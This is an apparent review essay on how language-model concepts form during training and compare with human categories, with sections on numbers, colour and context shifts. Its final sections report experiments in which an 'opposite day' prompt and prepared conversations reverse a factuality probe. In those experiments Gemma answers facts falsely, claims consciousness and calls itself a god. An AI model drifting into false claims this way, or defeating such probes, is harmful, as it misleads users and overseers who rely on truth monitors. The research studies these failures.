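A model's concepts can keep changing after its test scores have stopped improving. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how Pythia-1B learns to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the farmer is" and "the farmers are". After 128 million training tokens, the model was still guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%. Its accuracy was over 90% after 4 billion tokens and then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. They fitted a crosscoder to the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the step at which Ge and colleagues saw features begin to form falls between the first two checkpoints.

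To find the features that matter for agreement, they estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much removing it would shift the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one. The relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the size of the effect there divided by the sum of its sizes at all three. Effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, for example, become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These are some of the features they found:

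| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The model's early features tend to respond to particular words or pieces of words, and its later ones to grammatical groups. Much of this shift happened between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, when accuracy hardly changed. The way a model produces its answers can therefore change considerably even when its score is stable.

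The relative indirect effect uses absolute sizes, so it can't show whether a feature has switched from helping to hurting. A feature that helps by 0.5 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.5 at another looks equally important at both. The measure does track importance better than decoder length, though. When Bayazit and colleagues removed the top features from Pythia-1B, the relative indirect effect had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.79 for decoder length. The trend towards abstraction is less certain, because it depends on people labelling a small number of features by hand, and features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret.

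Other models' representations also kept changing. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on grammatical agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations continued to change up to 3 trillion. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, at first had separate features for some grammatical roles in different languages. By 341 billion tokens, the features that mattered most for agreement overlapped more between languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet, though accuracy was already similar at 55 billion. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those it did share responded to punctuation or parentheses.

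Shani and colleagues found a similar two-stage course for everyday categories in OLMo-7B. At 57 checkpoints, they grouped the model's activations for their items and scored the groups against human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score rose from near 0 to about 0.45, roughly 80% of its final value, in the first 100,000 steps. They describe this as 10% of training, although 100,000 is 18% of the 557,000 steps they examined. The score was near 0 at their first checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens, whereas Pythia-1B had already learned grammatical agreement by that point. Some grammar may form before everyday categories, but the two models differ in size and training data.

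After step 100,000, the score improved slowly while the layer with the best match moved from 29 to 23. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a reorganisation in which semantic processing moves from deep to middle layers as the model finds more efficient encodings. However, layer 23 is still more than two-thirds of the way through OLMo-7B's 32 layers. The best-matching layer is also only where categories are easiest to recover, and the model may use them elsewhere.

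### When is a concept sufficient for the output?

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested use more directly. They used four standard mathematical methods to break activations into components, which need not correspond to concepts that people would recognise. They gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, forming a set of weights called a mask. They then multiplied each component by its weight, added the results to get a simplified activation, and put it back into the model to see whether the model's predictions changed.

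They fitted each mask to one of four targets, with a penalty on the total weight:

- Reconstruction: rebuild the original activation.
- Decodability: preserve what a newly fitted linear map, followed by the model's own output layer, can predict from the activation.
- Output: preserve the predictions of the model itself.
- Transfer: use components from an earlier checkpoint to rebuild the final checkpoint's activations, through a learned map.

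The typical results across seven models with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters were:

| Target | Weight kept | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Error in rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 73.0% | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Decodability | 83.4% | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| Output | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| Transfer | 28.6% | 2.68 | 1.006 |

Replacing every activation with the average activation would give an error of 1. The masks fitted to the output therefore removed nearly all the variation in the activations, yet the models' predictions hardly changed.

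A larger error in a representation can change the output less than a smaller one, because later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For small errors, the change in the output is roughly half the sensitivity times the square of the error. An error of 3 in a direction with sensitivity 0.01 changes the output by 0.045, while an error of 0.5 in a direction with sensitivity 1 changes it by 0.125. A probe can read a concept from a direction that has little effect on the rest of the model.

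But a model probably needs more components than the 6.6% figure suggests. Bernas and colleagues masked the output of one feed-forward block at a time. Because each block adds its output to a running total, the contributions of the earlier blocks still reached the later layers. In one model, 31% of the masks fitted to the output kept no component at more than half its strength. In those cases, the block may not have mattered much for the prediction.

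Bernas and colleagues also did not answer the question in their title. They did not estimate when a component first became sufficient or follow individual concepts over time. Their first checkpoint of Pythia-410M was at step 10,000, well after features began to form in the Pythia models that Ge and colleagues studied. The models did not share a common trend. The masks tended to preserve predictions less well at later checkpoints in the three Pythia models, but they preserved them better in EuroBERT-210M, which predicts missing words.

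### Do concepts settle?

Concept directions seem to become more stable during training. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. After that the directions rotated more slowly, and they ended clearly similar to those just after the turn. Many of these features barely existed before step 1,000 and had no well-defined direction, so the turn may not be a change in existing concepts. Most features that formed were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. That figure understates their persistence, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, and a feature that formed at that step and lasted to the end would be present in only 66%.

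Features also become easier to decode. Ge and colleagues trained a new probe at each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active, and the probes' errors generally fell as the feature's decoder length grew. The labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the test doesn't show that the features match human concepts.

Many of the features with the most causal importance in Pythia-1B after 4 billion training tokens were still important after 286 billion, but others lost their importance and new ones became important. The feature for "woman" was important at first, then much less so, then more so again. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that helped with subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are" by marking the phrase between subject and verb. Which of the three contributed most changed during training. The model's ability to make verbs agree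 was more stable than any one feature's contribution to it.

None of these studies directly measured whether concepts keep their relations to one another during training. Shani and colleagues compared each checkpoint with human categories, but two checkpoints can have the same score while making different mistakes, since one might group tomatoes with fruit and the other bats with birds. Representational similarity analysis of successive checkpoints could test whether the relations persist. The transfer test of Bernas and colleagues comes closest to measuring continuity, but its rebuilt activations were typically no better than the average activation. Excluding the final checkpoint mapped onto itself, the latest checkpoint changed the output only about 4% less than the earliest did. With a map this poor, such a small difference is not good evidence for or against concepts settling during training.

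Whether a model's verdicts settle during training is also largely untested. Accuracy on grammatical agreement can hold steady even if the model gets different sentences right at different checkpoints, and these sentences have clear answers, so they don't test borderline cases. To find out whether the boundary of "fruit" settles, researchers would have to ask successive checkpoints about cases such as olives and check whether the answers stop changing.

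## How do a model's categories compare with the approximate categories of perception?

Researchers usually judge a language model's categories against human categories, which are also approximate. People hear some gradual changes in sound as abrupt ones. They also disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit, and some give a different answer when asked again a few weeks later.

### How people categorise

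The syllables "ba" and "pa" differ mainly in how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate after the lips open. If experimenters lengthen this delay in equal steps, English speakers hear "ba" up to a certain point and "pa" beyond it, with few ambiguous sounds in between. They also tell two sounds apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of that point. Psychologists call this categorical perception, which Liberman and colleagues first demonstrated for speech in 1957. Colour shows similar effects. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and Winawer and colleagues found in 2007 that Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the words for them differed.

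Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, lists three signs of categorical perception:

- People's labels switch abruptly at the boundary.
- People discriminate best at the boundary, and better than their labels alone would predict.
- In the internal representation, two items on opposite sides lie further apart than two equally different items on the same side.

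Listeners have to tell sounds apart better than their labels predict, because listeners who remembered only "ba" or "pa" would also find sounds with different labels easy to tell apart. McMurray argued in 2022 that many published demonstrations fail this test.

Perception also compresses quantities. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that people notice is roughly a constant fraction of the starting amount. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 1,020 grams to notice a change from 1,000. A logarithmic scale captures this because it turns equal ratios into equal distances. For example, ln(102/100) and ln(1,020/1,000) are both about 0.02. In an earlier study, Cacioli found that language models space numbers in much the same way.

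Membership in everyday categories is often a matter of degree. In 1975, Eleanor Rosch had 209 English speakers rate 565 items on how well each exemplified its category. They rated robins and canaries as better examples of birds than penguins and emus. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) describes how such ratings predict other behaviour. People are quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category, and they more readily extend a new fact to all birds when they learn it about robins than about penguins. Rosch proposed that people organise a category around a prototype, a central example that other members resemble to varying degrees. On a rival theory, people compare new items with instances they remember.

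People's category judgments are unstable. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) recounts two classic studies. Labov showed people drawings of containers and found that they agreed on the names of typical cups and bowls but not on shapes in between. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people in 1978 whether items belonged to categories such as "fruit", then asked them again a few weeks later. People often contradicted their earlier answers on borderline cases such as tomatoes. Barsalou reported in 1987 that people's rankings of how typical items are of a category also differed from one person to the next, changed somewhat when the same person repeated the task, and changed when people adopted another point of view.

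Human ratings are noisy, which alone could make a model disagree with them, but averaging over many people removes most of the noise. Even if the ratings of any two people correlated at only 0.4, the averages of two groups of 200 people would correlate at about 0.99. The average is stable, although it still reflects the outlook of the people who took part.

### Is there a boundary between 9 and 10?

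Cacioli looked for stretched distances in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's activations over four sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. He then used representational similarity analysis to compare these distances with several templates. The main comparison was between a continuous template, in which the distance between x and y is |ln x − ln y|, and a template that adds 1 to this distance if one number has a single digit and the other has two.

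The boost makes a large difference near the boundary. In the continuous template, 8 and 9 are ln(9/8) = 0.118 apart, and 9 and 10 are slightly closer, at ln(10/9) = 0.105. With the boost, 9 and 10 are 1.105 apart, which is more than the distance from 4 to 9 (0.811) or from 10 to 20 (0.693).

Cacioli compared only the order of the distances, from the closest pair to the furthest. With a boost of 1, every pair that crosses the boundary is further apart than every pair that doesn't. Any boost above about 0.71 would produce the same order, so a good fit shows that the boundary matters but not how much distance it adds.

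The table shows how much the boost improved the rank correlation with the models' distances, averaged over the middle layers that Cacioli used for his main test. The ranges cover the six models.

| Values | Boundary tested | Gain from the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | 10 | 0.023 to 0.087 |
| 11 to 19 | 15 (control) | negative |
| 70 to 130 | 100 | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| 130 to 170 | 150 (control) | 0.012 to 0.042 |
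| −20 to 100 °C | 22 °C (cold to hot) | −0.069 to −0.009 |

The effect at 100 is large and clear. The effect at 10 is less certain, because the gains there overlap with those at the control, 150, where the number of digits doesn't change. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the gain was 0.023 at 10 and 0.017 at 150. Cacioli suggests that the boundary at 100 may affect the control, but all the numbers in the control are above 100, so it isn't obvious how this would happen.

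Other measurements support a boundary at 10. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbouring numbers, whereas steps at 15 were about average. Ten is also a round number, which might account for some of the extra length. Logarithmic spacing explained part of the variation in distance, and crossing the boundary explained a further 5% to 27%.

Cacioli reports that the effect is 4 to 13 times larger at 100 than at 10. This ratio doesn't show that the boundary at 100 is that much sharper, because the boost had little room to improve the fit around 10. Without the boost, the continuous template's best correlation was already 0.60 to 0.93 around 10, depending on the model, but only 0.14 to 0.44 around 100.

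### Does this deserve the name "perception"?

Cacioli concludes that the written form of numbers is enough to produce the geometry of categorical perception, whether or not the model has learned the category. Most tokenizers in his study split "10" into two tokens but keep "9" as one, so the input changes abruptly at that boundary. Order alone produces little of the effect. When he replaced the numbers with invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket" and stated their order in the prompt, the models arranged the words in order, but adding a boost in the middle of the sequence improved the fit by at most 0.017.

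Llama 3 complicates this account. Its tokenizer has a single token for each of 9, 10, 99 and 100, yet its gain at 100 (0.319 for the instruction-tuned version) was larger than Gemma's or Mistral's. Before training, nothing makes Llama's token for "10" more similar to "11" than to "9", so Llama must have learned at least part of the effect from how people use numbers in text. For instance, many English publications spell out numbers below ten and use digits from 10 upwards, so "9" and "10" tend to occur in different contexts.

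The behavioural evidence is also incomplete. Cacioli could not run the usual discrimination test, because four of the models almost always picked the larger of two numbers and the other two answered at chance. He measured confidence instead, and in five of the six models it was higher for pairs that crossed the boundary than for pairs with the same ratio on one side of it. But when he moved Llama's activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, confidence changed by 0.621 at layer 5 and only 0.018 at layer 16. The boundary is clearest in the middle and later layers, where it seems to have little effect on this task.

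Some models showed the stretched boundary without naming the category correctly. Cacioli asked models whether a number had one digit or two, offering the two answers in both orders. Gemma's answer switched sharply at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12, but the answers of Llama, Mistral and Phi did not switch. Phi also did no better than chance when asked which of two numbers was larger, so it may be bad at questions with two options. This is a less likely explanation for Llama and Mistral, which answered the question about size almost perfectly. But Mistral's answers about digits depended mostly on which option came first, so it might have done better if asked another way.

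"Categorical geometry" seems a better name for this finding than "categorical perception". In the speech experiments, the delay changes smoothly and the boundary comes from the listener, whereas the written forms "9" and "10" differ abruptly before any reader or model processes them. People show a similar effect when they read numbers. Hinrichs and colleagues found in 1981 that the time people take to compare two-digit numbers jumps at decade boundaries, and later studies suggest that readers process tens and units separately.

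The weekday experiment by Gupta and colleagues is closer to the original design. They moved between days in equal steps along a smooth scale, so the abrupt changes came from the model, much as the abrupt change from "ba" to "pa" comes from the listener.

### Why was there no jump between cold and hot?

In the temperature test, the boost made the fit worse in all six models. Cacioli takes this as strong evidence that knowing a verbal category such as "hot" isn't enough to stretch the distances when the written form stays the same. He cautions that the boundary between "hot" and "cold" is fuzzy and that a sharper category might give a different result.

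Another problem is that the test's temperatures, which run from −20 to 100 °C, change in written form several times. The minus sign disappears at 0, and the number of digits changes at 10 and 100. If the models separate numbers by their digits, as Cacioli argues, these changes would worsen the fit of any template whose only boundary is at 22. The poor fit may therefore come partly from the effect he found in the other experiment.

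The fuzziness of the boundary matters too, because a model that used "hot" and "cold" as people do would have no reason to show a jump at 22 °C. Water at that temperature is cool for a bath and warm for a drink. Misra and Rayz tested how RoBERTa, an older model with extra training in judging whether one sentence follows from another, applies such words. Given "It is 70 degrees in the living room", it assigned these probabilities to the sentences that might follow from it:

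| "It is ... in the living room" | Probability that it follows |
|---|---|
| cold | 0.002 |
| cool | 0.928 |
| warm | 0.902 |
| hot | 0.713 |

RoBERTa treated "cool", "warm" and "hot" as overlapping descriptions, and its scores for "hot" were roughly the square of its scores for "warm". In fuzzy set theory, which gives each item a degree of membership between 0 and 1, squaring that degree is a standard way to represent "very". A temperature that is warm to degree 0.9 is very warm to degree 0.81, and one that is warm to degree 0.5 is very warm to degree 0.25. RoBERTa's scores for "hot" were therefore close to those expected for "very warm".

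The pattern was noisy. At 50 °C, the model leaned more towards "cold" than "hot", perhaps because most temperatures in its training data were in Fahrenheit. The probability that a sentence follows also isn't a degree of membership. But the results suggest that a language model can have usable categories of temperature without a sharp boundary. The absence of a jump in Cacioli's six models is compatible with this.

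### Do models know which members are typical?

Shani and colleagues applied the grouping test they used on OLMo-7B's checkpoints to more than 40 models and also examined the internal structure of categories. Their 1,049 items came from 34 categories in the studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg.

At each model's best layer, the average match with human categories (adjusted mutual information, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.55. Model size made little difference in English, and BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. These figures are somewhat inflated because each model's best layer was chosen after seeing the results. It is unclear how much of the structure is already present before the first layer, because the paper reports conflicting scores for the models' input embeddings, the lists of numbers they look up for each token. Its text gives an average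 of about 0.45, but the scores in its appendix range from about 0 to 0.29.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category's name ("robin" to "bird", for example), then correlated these similarities with human typicality ratings. For most models that predict the next token, the correlation was below 0.2. It was higher for BERT-large (0.25 to 0.38, depending on the study) and Word2Vec (0.35 to 0.44). Correlations were often even lower at the layers that separated the categories best, where BERT-large's fell to between −0.12 and 0.15. Since the human ratings are averages over many people, noise in them is unlikely to explain such low figures.

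But this test assumes that a typical member has an embedding similar to that of the category's name. The words "robin" and "bird" differ in ways unrelated to typicality. "Robin" is also a person's name, for example, and "bird" is a more general term that occurs in different sentences.

Misra and colleagues tested the models' predictions instead. They measured the probability each model assigned to "bird" after "A robin is a", and did the same for all 565 of Rosch's items. The correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. The models all dated from 2021 or earlier and included versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. When Shani and colleagues compared input embeddings with Rosch's 1975 ratings, the correlations were only 0.06 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 for RoBERTa-large. The two studies may not have used the same versions of these models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models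 learn more about typicality than embedding similarity shows.

The models' predictions were still far from human judgments, and distinguished typical from atypical members less sharply than people did. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words did almost as well as some of the smaller models, so part of the correlation probably comes from common phrases. Misra and colleagues also taught the models a made-up fact about one kind of animal or object, such as "Robins can dax", and measured how probable this made "All birds can dax". Typical members again had more influence, but only modestly.

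### Do models compress too much?

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models "aggressively compress" their concepts, whereas people keep less efficient but richer ones. They base this on a score that adds two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is. For n items, with n₁ in the first group, n₂ in the second and so on, it is

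log₂ n − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + ...)/n.

Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Putting all eight in one group reduces it to 0, and giving each its own group raises it to 3. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Shani and colleagues set β to 1, so complexity and distortion count equally, and a lower L means a better balance. The groups they derived from the models had a lower L than human categories at every number of groups they tried.

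However, the method strongly favours the models' groups. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4 and tuna at 5. People would group the three birds together, but grouping by distance alone would put penguin with tuna.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / tuna | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, tuna | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

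Shani and colleagues formed the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm that searches for the groups with the lowest distortion. Here it would produce the second grouping, which has a much better score even though it separates the penguin from the other birds. When the human and model groupings have the same number of groups, k-means has a built-in advantage on distortion, one of the two parts of the score. Human categories score worse because they don't follow the model's distances, as the match of 0.55 had already shown.

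This assumes that the distances for the human categories come from the model, because the formula requires a position for every item and the human data contain only categories and ratings. If the positions came from the ratings instead, the human and model distortions would be in different units and the comparison would mean even less.

The result also depends on scale. If we divide every position in the example by four, distortion falls to a sixteenth. The human grouping then scores 0.95 and the other one 1.02, so the human grouping does better, although only the units of the model's representation have changed. Comparing values of L therefore requires a justified choice of scale and of β.

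A low L also isn't evidence that a model has discarded distinctions, because the researchers' algorithm merges the items, while the model still has a separate activation for each one. Shani and colleagues call their metrics a proxy and "one lens among many", and they found no significant relation between L and performance on a general-knowledge test across 13 models. Even so, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, cites the study for the claim that models' embeddings discard fine distinctions that people keep. The weak typicality correlations give that claim some support, but L adds very little.

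### Colour naming

Colour is a better domain for testing efficiency because researchers can measure the distances between colours independently of any language model. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) compares colour words across American English and 110 languages from non-industrialised societies, using the standard grid of 330 coloured chips.

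They treat naming as a game in which a speaker sees a chip and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. More words make the listener's guesses more accurate but also make the vocabulary more complex. Complexity is the information that the word carries about what the speaker has in mind, I(M;W). Accuracy is the information that it carries about the colour itself, I(W;U). The best possible vocabulary minimises

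I(M;W) − β I(W;U),

where β sets the value of accuracy. If β is 1 or less, the best choice is a single word for every colour, which costs nothing and conveys nothing. As β increases, the best vocabulary divides into more and more categories. Calculating it for every β gives a curve that shows the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

All the languages were close to this curve, but at different points along it. Complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.65 bits among the 110 languages, about as much information as two to six equally common words with sharp boundaries would carry. Human categories thus look efficient for colour, while Shani and colleagues found them inefficient for birds and furniture. This may be partly because Zaslavsky and colleagues took their distances from a model of human colour vision. People's categories are likely to fit human distances better than a language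 model's.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same task. For each chip, they gave the model the red, green and blue values or, if it accepts images, a coloured square, and asked it to choose from a list of English colour words. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to the categories of English speakers, though no model matched them exactly. Many others made fewer distinctions than English speakers do. Larger, instruction-tuned models generally did better, but Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. Two models had categories that looked more like those of other languages in the survey, even though speakers of those languages have written very little of the text that models are trained on.

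A model's choice of colour words depends on its knowledge of language as well as its vision. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their language part, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. The versions preferred different colour words.

A model may name colours as English speakers do only because it has read so much English, so Imel and Zaslavsky also used invented words. They randomly assigned words such as "tovo" and "feglu" to the chips and showed the model a small sample of these pairings in the prompt. The model then named all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Over many rounds of this procedure, known as iterated learning, the initial examples come to have less influence and the learner's own tendencies more. Xu and colleagues did the same with people in 2013, in chains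 of 13 learners, and random naming systems gradually came to resemble real ones.

The models' systems also became more efficient and more similar to human ones, so their colour categories don't come only from copying English usage. But only Gemini 2.0 produced the full range of complexity that people do. The other models ended with simpler systems, which is more direct evidence of excessive compression than L provides, because here the models merged the colours themselves. The simpler systems may also reflect a weaker ability to learn from examples in a prompt, since Gemini 2.0 was the strongest of the tested models at this.

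Efficient categories aren't necessarily human-like. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, generated artificial systems by choosing prototype colours at random and naming each colour chip according to its distance from them. These systems tended to be more efficient than real languages, yet 38% were unlike any language in the survey. Small neural networks came closer to human systems when each generation both learned from the previous one and used the words to communicate. The result was less clear when they did only one of these. If communication also shapes human colour words, a high efficiency score doesn't show that a model has the same categories as people, and human categories can be less efficient than the optimum without preserving any extra meaning.

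### Where the analogy fails

The analogy with perception is much stronger for how categories are laid out than for how they are corrected. Someone who calls a colour chip green can look again, compare it with another chip and notice that it is bluer than it first seemed. The word leaves out the chip's precise shade, but the person can still see that shade and use it as evidence against the word. A text model receives the word "green" without the shade, after the writer has already decided which side of the boundary the colour falls on.

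This difference is a matter of degree. Red, green and blue values restore much of the detail that color words leave out, although they reach the model as strings of digits, which are also discrete. Models that accept images receive the shades more directly. Text can also contain corrections, as in "the paint looked green in the shop but blue on the wall", but the model has only the writer's report to go on.

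Human and model answers also vary in different ways. The people in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study changed their answers to the same question within a few weeks. A model with fixed weights computes essentially the same probabilities whenever it receives the same prompt, so its answers can differ only because the software usually picks each word at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 when asked whether a tomato is a fruit, it will answer "no" fairly often, even though that probability stays essentially the same. To test how stable a model's category boundary is, researchers therefore have to change the prompt, for example by rewording the question or changing the text before it.

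## Does a concept stay the same from one context to the next?

Shifts in activations between contexts are usually harmless if a concept keeps its relations to other concepts and a probe fitted in one context still works in another. During some conversations, however, a probe for factual answers starts to score false answers above true ones.

### How does context move a word?

Hu and colleagues measured the movement in 23 base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. They put about 1,000 English words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", where w is the word. Five other prompts framed the word by its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five prompts minus its activation in the neutral prompt. For example,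 if the activation for "justice" is (2, 1) in the neutral prompt and (3, 3) in the prompt about feelings, its displacement is (1, 2).

If a framing only shifted the whole space, every word would have the same displacement. Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates, because the direction along which the displacements vary most (the first principal component) accounts for only 7.3% to 14.6% of their variance. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first, so these percentages would not reflect a shift shared by all the words.

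Another of their measurements suggests such a shift. The displacements typically point about 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, depending on the model and layer, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees from it. By this estimate, all the words share roughly 40% to 60% of a typical displacement, measured by squared length. The weekdays that Gupta and colleagues studied in web text also moved mostly together.

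The part that is specific to each word follows some patterns. The more concrete a word is, the closer its displacement lies to the average direction, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 in the four models examined most closely. Words that resemble many other words in Word2Vec move less far (−0.22 to −0.32). Hu and colleagues chose the words so that these two properties were almost uncorrelated, so neither effect explains the other. Both effects are modest, with the strongest correlation accounting for about a sixth of the variation in rank.

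The patterns also carry over between models. In Qwen, "mercy" moves much as "pity" and "kindness" do. A researcher who knows how most of the words move in Llama, but not how "mercy" does, can predict its displacement there by combining Llama's displacements for "pity", "kindness" and the other known words, with weights taken from Qwen. Hu and colleagues tested this method on the 20% of words they had held out, using Qwen2.5-7B as the source and three models from other developers as targets. It predicted both the length and the direction of the displacements better than the same method with shuffled weights, even after they subtracted the average displacement.

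### Do relations hold while positions move?

Hu and colleagues explain how concepts can be both stable and flexible by claiming that the relations between concepts hold while each concept moves in its own way. These two claims are in tension. If "cat" is at (0, 0) and "dog" is at (1, 0), and both move by (3, 2), they are still 1 apart. If "dog" moves by (4, 2) instead, the distance doubles. Relations can therefore hold only if the movement that concepts don't share is small compared with the distances between them, as it was for the weekdays.

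The evidence from Hu and colleagues mostly compares two models given the same context, rather than one model across contexts. For most pairs of models, the similarity of their relations was above 0.7 (1 is a perfect match) at nearly every depth. But both models could place "knife" close to "spoon" in a prompt about categories and close to "wound" in a prompt about feelings. Their relations would then match in each context, even though they had changed between contexts. Relations plausibly stay mostly the same across ordinary sentences, but this is less well established than the similarity between models.

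### How can a probe for facts survive opposite day?

Lampinen and colleagues tested longer contexts using the factuality direction described earlier, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They wrote two kinds of yes/no questions with the help of a language model, then removed the ambiguous ones by hand. Generic questions cover basic science and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?". Topical questions cover the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia (subjective experiences)?".

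Lampinen and colleagues fitted their logistic regression probe to 90% of the generic questions, so that factual answers scored high and non-factual ones low. They then placed questions at the end of a conversation and applied the probe without refitting it.

To summarise the scores, they used a margin. If a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer and φ is the probe's score, then

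margin = the sum over all questions of φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻).

Suppose there are two questions, and a conversation changes the scores for the second:

| | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before and after | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Question 2, before | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Question 2, after | −2 | 2 | −4 |

The margin falls from 7 to 1 but stays positive, even though the probe's result on the second question is now reversed. A single margin for all questions could therefore hide a reversal on one topic, so Lampinen and colleagues calculated separate margins for generic and topical questions.

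The researchers fitted their first probe only to questions with no text before them. They then tested it by adding a short exchange before each question, in which the user says that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples of wrong answers follow. After this exchange, the probe scored false answers above true ones, and Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and the smaller Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern.

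The first probe probably tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. That answer is normally the factual one, so ordinary questions can't show which of the two a probe tracks. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe with opposite-day examples included, labelled by whether the answers were factually true. The new probe had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the prompt called for the truth. They used it in the experiments that followed.

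### What happened over the conversations?

Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma two prepared conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god.

In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same while the margin for topical questions became negative. Gemma's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

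| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Philosophers disagree about the correct answers to the consciousness questions. Lampinen and colleagues count the model's denial that it has qualia as factual. The chakra conversation avoids most of this difficulty and also produced the larger change in accuracy.

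The reversal appeared at about the same layers where factuality first became reliably decodable, and it persisted through the later ones. The result was similar when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies instead of using replies written by someone else. They also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent scores across "yes" and "no" answers. It was less reliable than the probe, and after a conversation it often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

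Among the three sizes of Gemma tested, larger models changed more. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version than in the largest, and the 4-billion version changed little, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. Three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect that even larger models will avoid this change.

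The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that predicted, just before the answer, whether "yes" was correct. Adding this direction made Gemma more inclined to say "yes" to every question when there was no prior conversation, but more inclined to say "no" after the chakra conversation. It still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

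### Is this role-play or a change of belief?

Lampinen and colleagues think that Gemma's representations adapt to the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the factuality scores swung back and forth after a few turns as the speaker changed. In another test, they added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user says that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The topical margin then recovered substantially but stayed below zero.

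Stories had much less effect than conversations. The margin barely changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did. Reading false or doubtful statements is therefore not enough to cause the full reversal. It also seems to matter that the model appears as the speaker and makes the statements sincerely.

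So far, "belief" has meant only that the model treats a statement as true. Gemma's beliefs about chakras did change in that sense, since it answered every question about them wrongly. But its weights stayed the same, so it would answer most of those questions correctly in a new conversation. The two readings differ on whether Gemma still represents the correct answer while it is playing the role.

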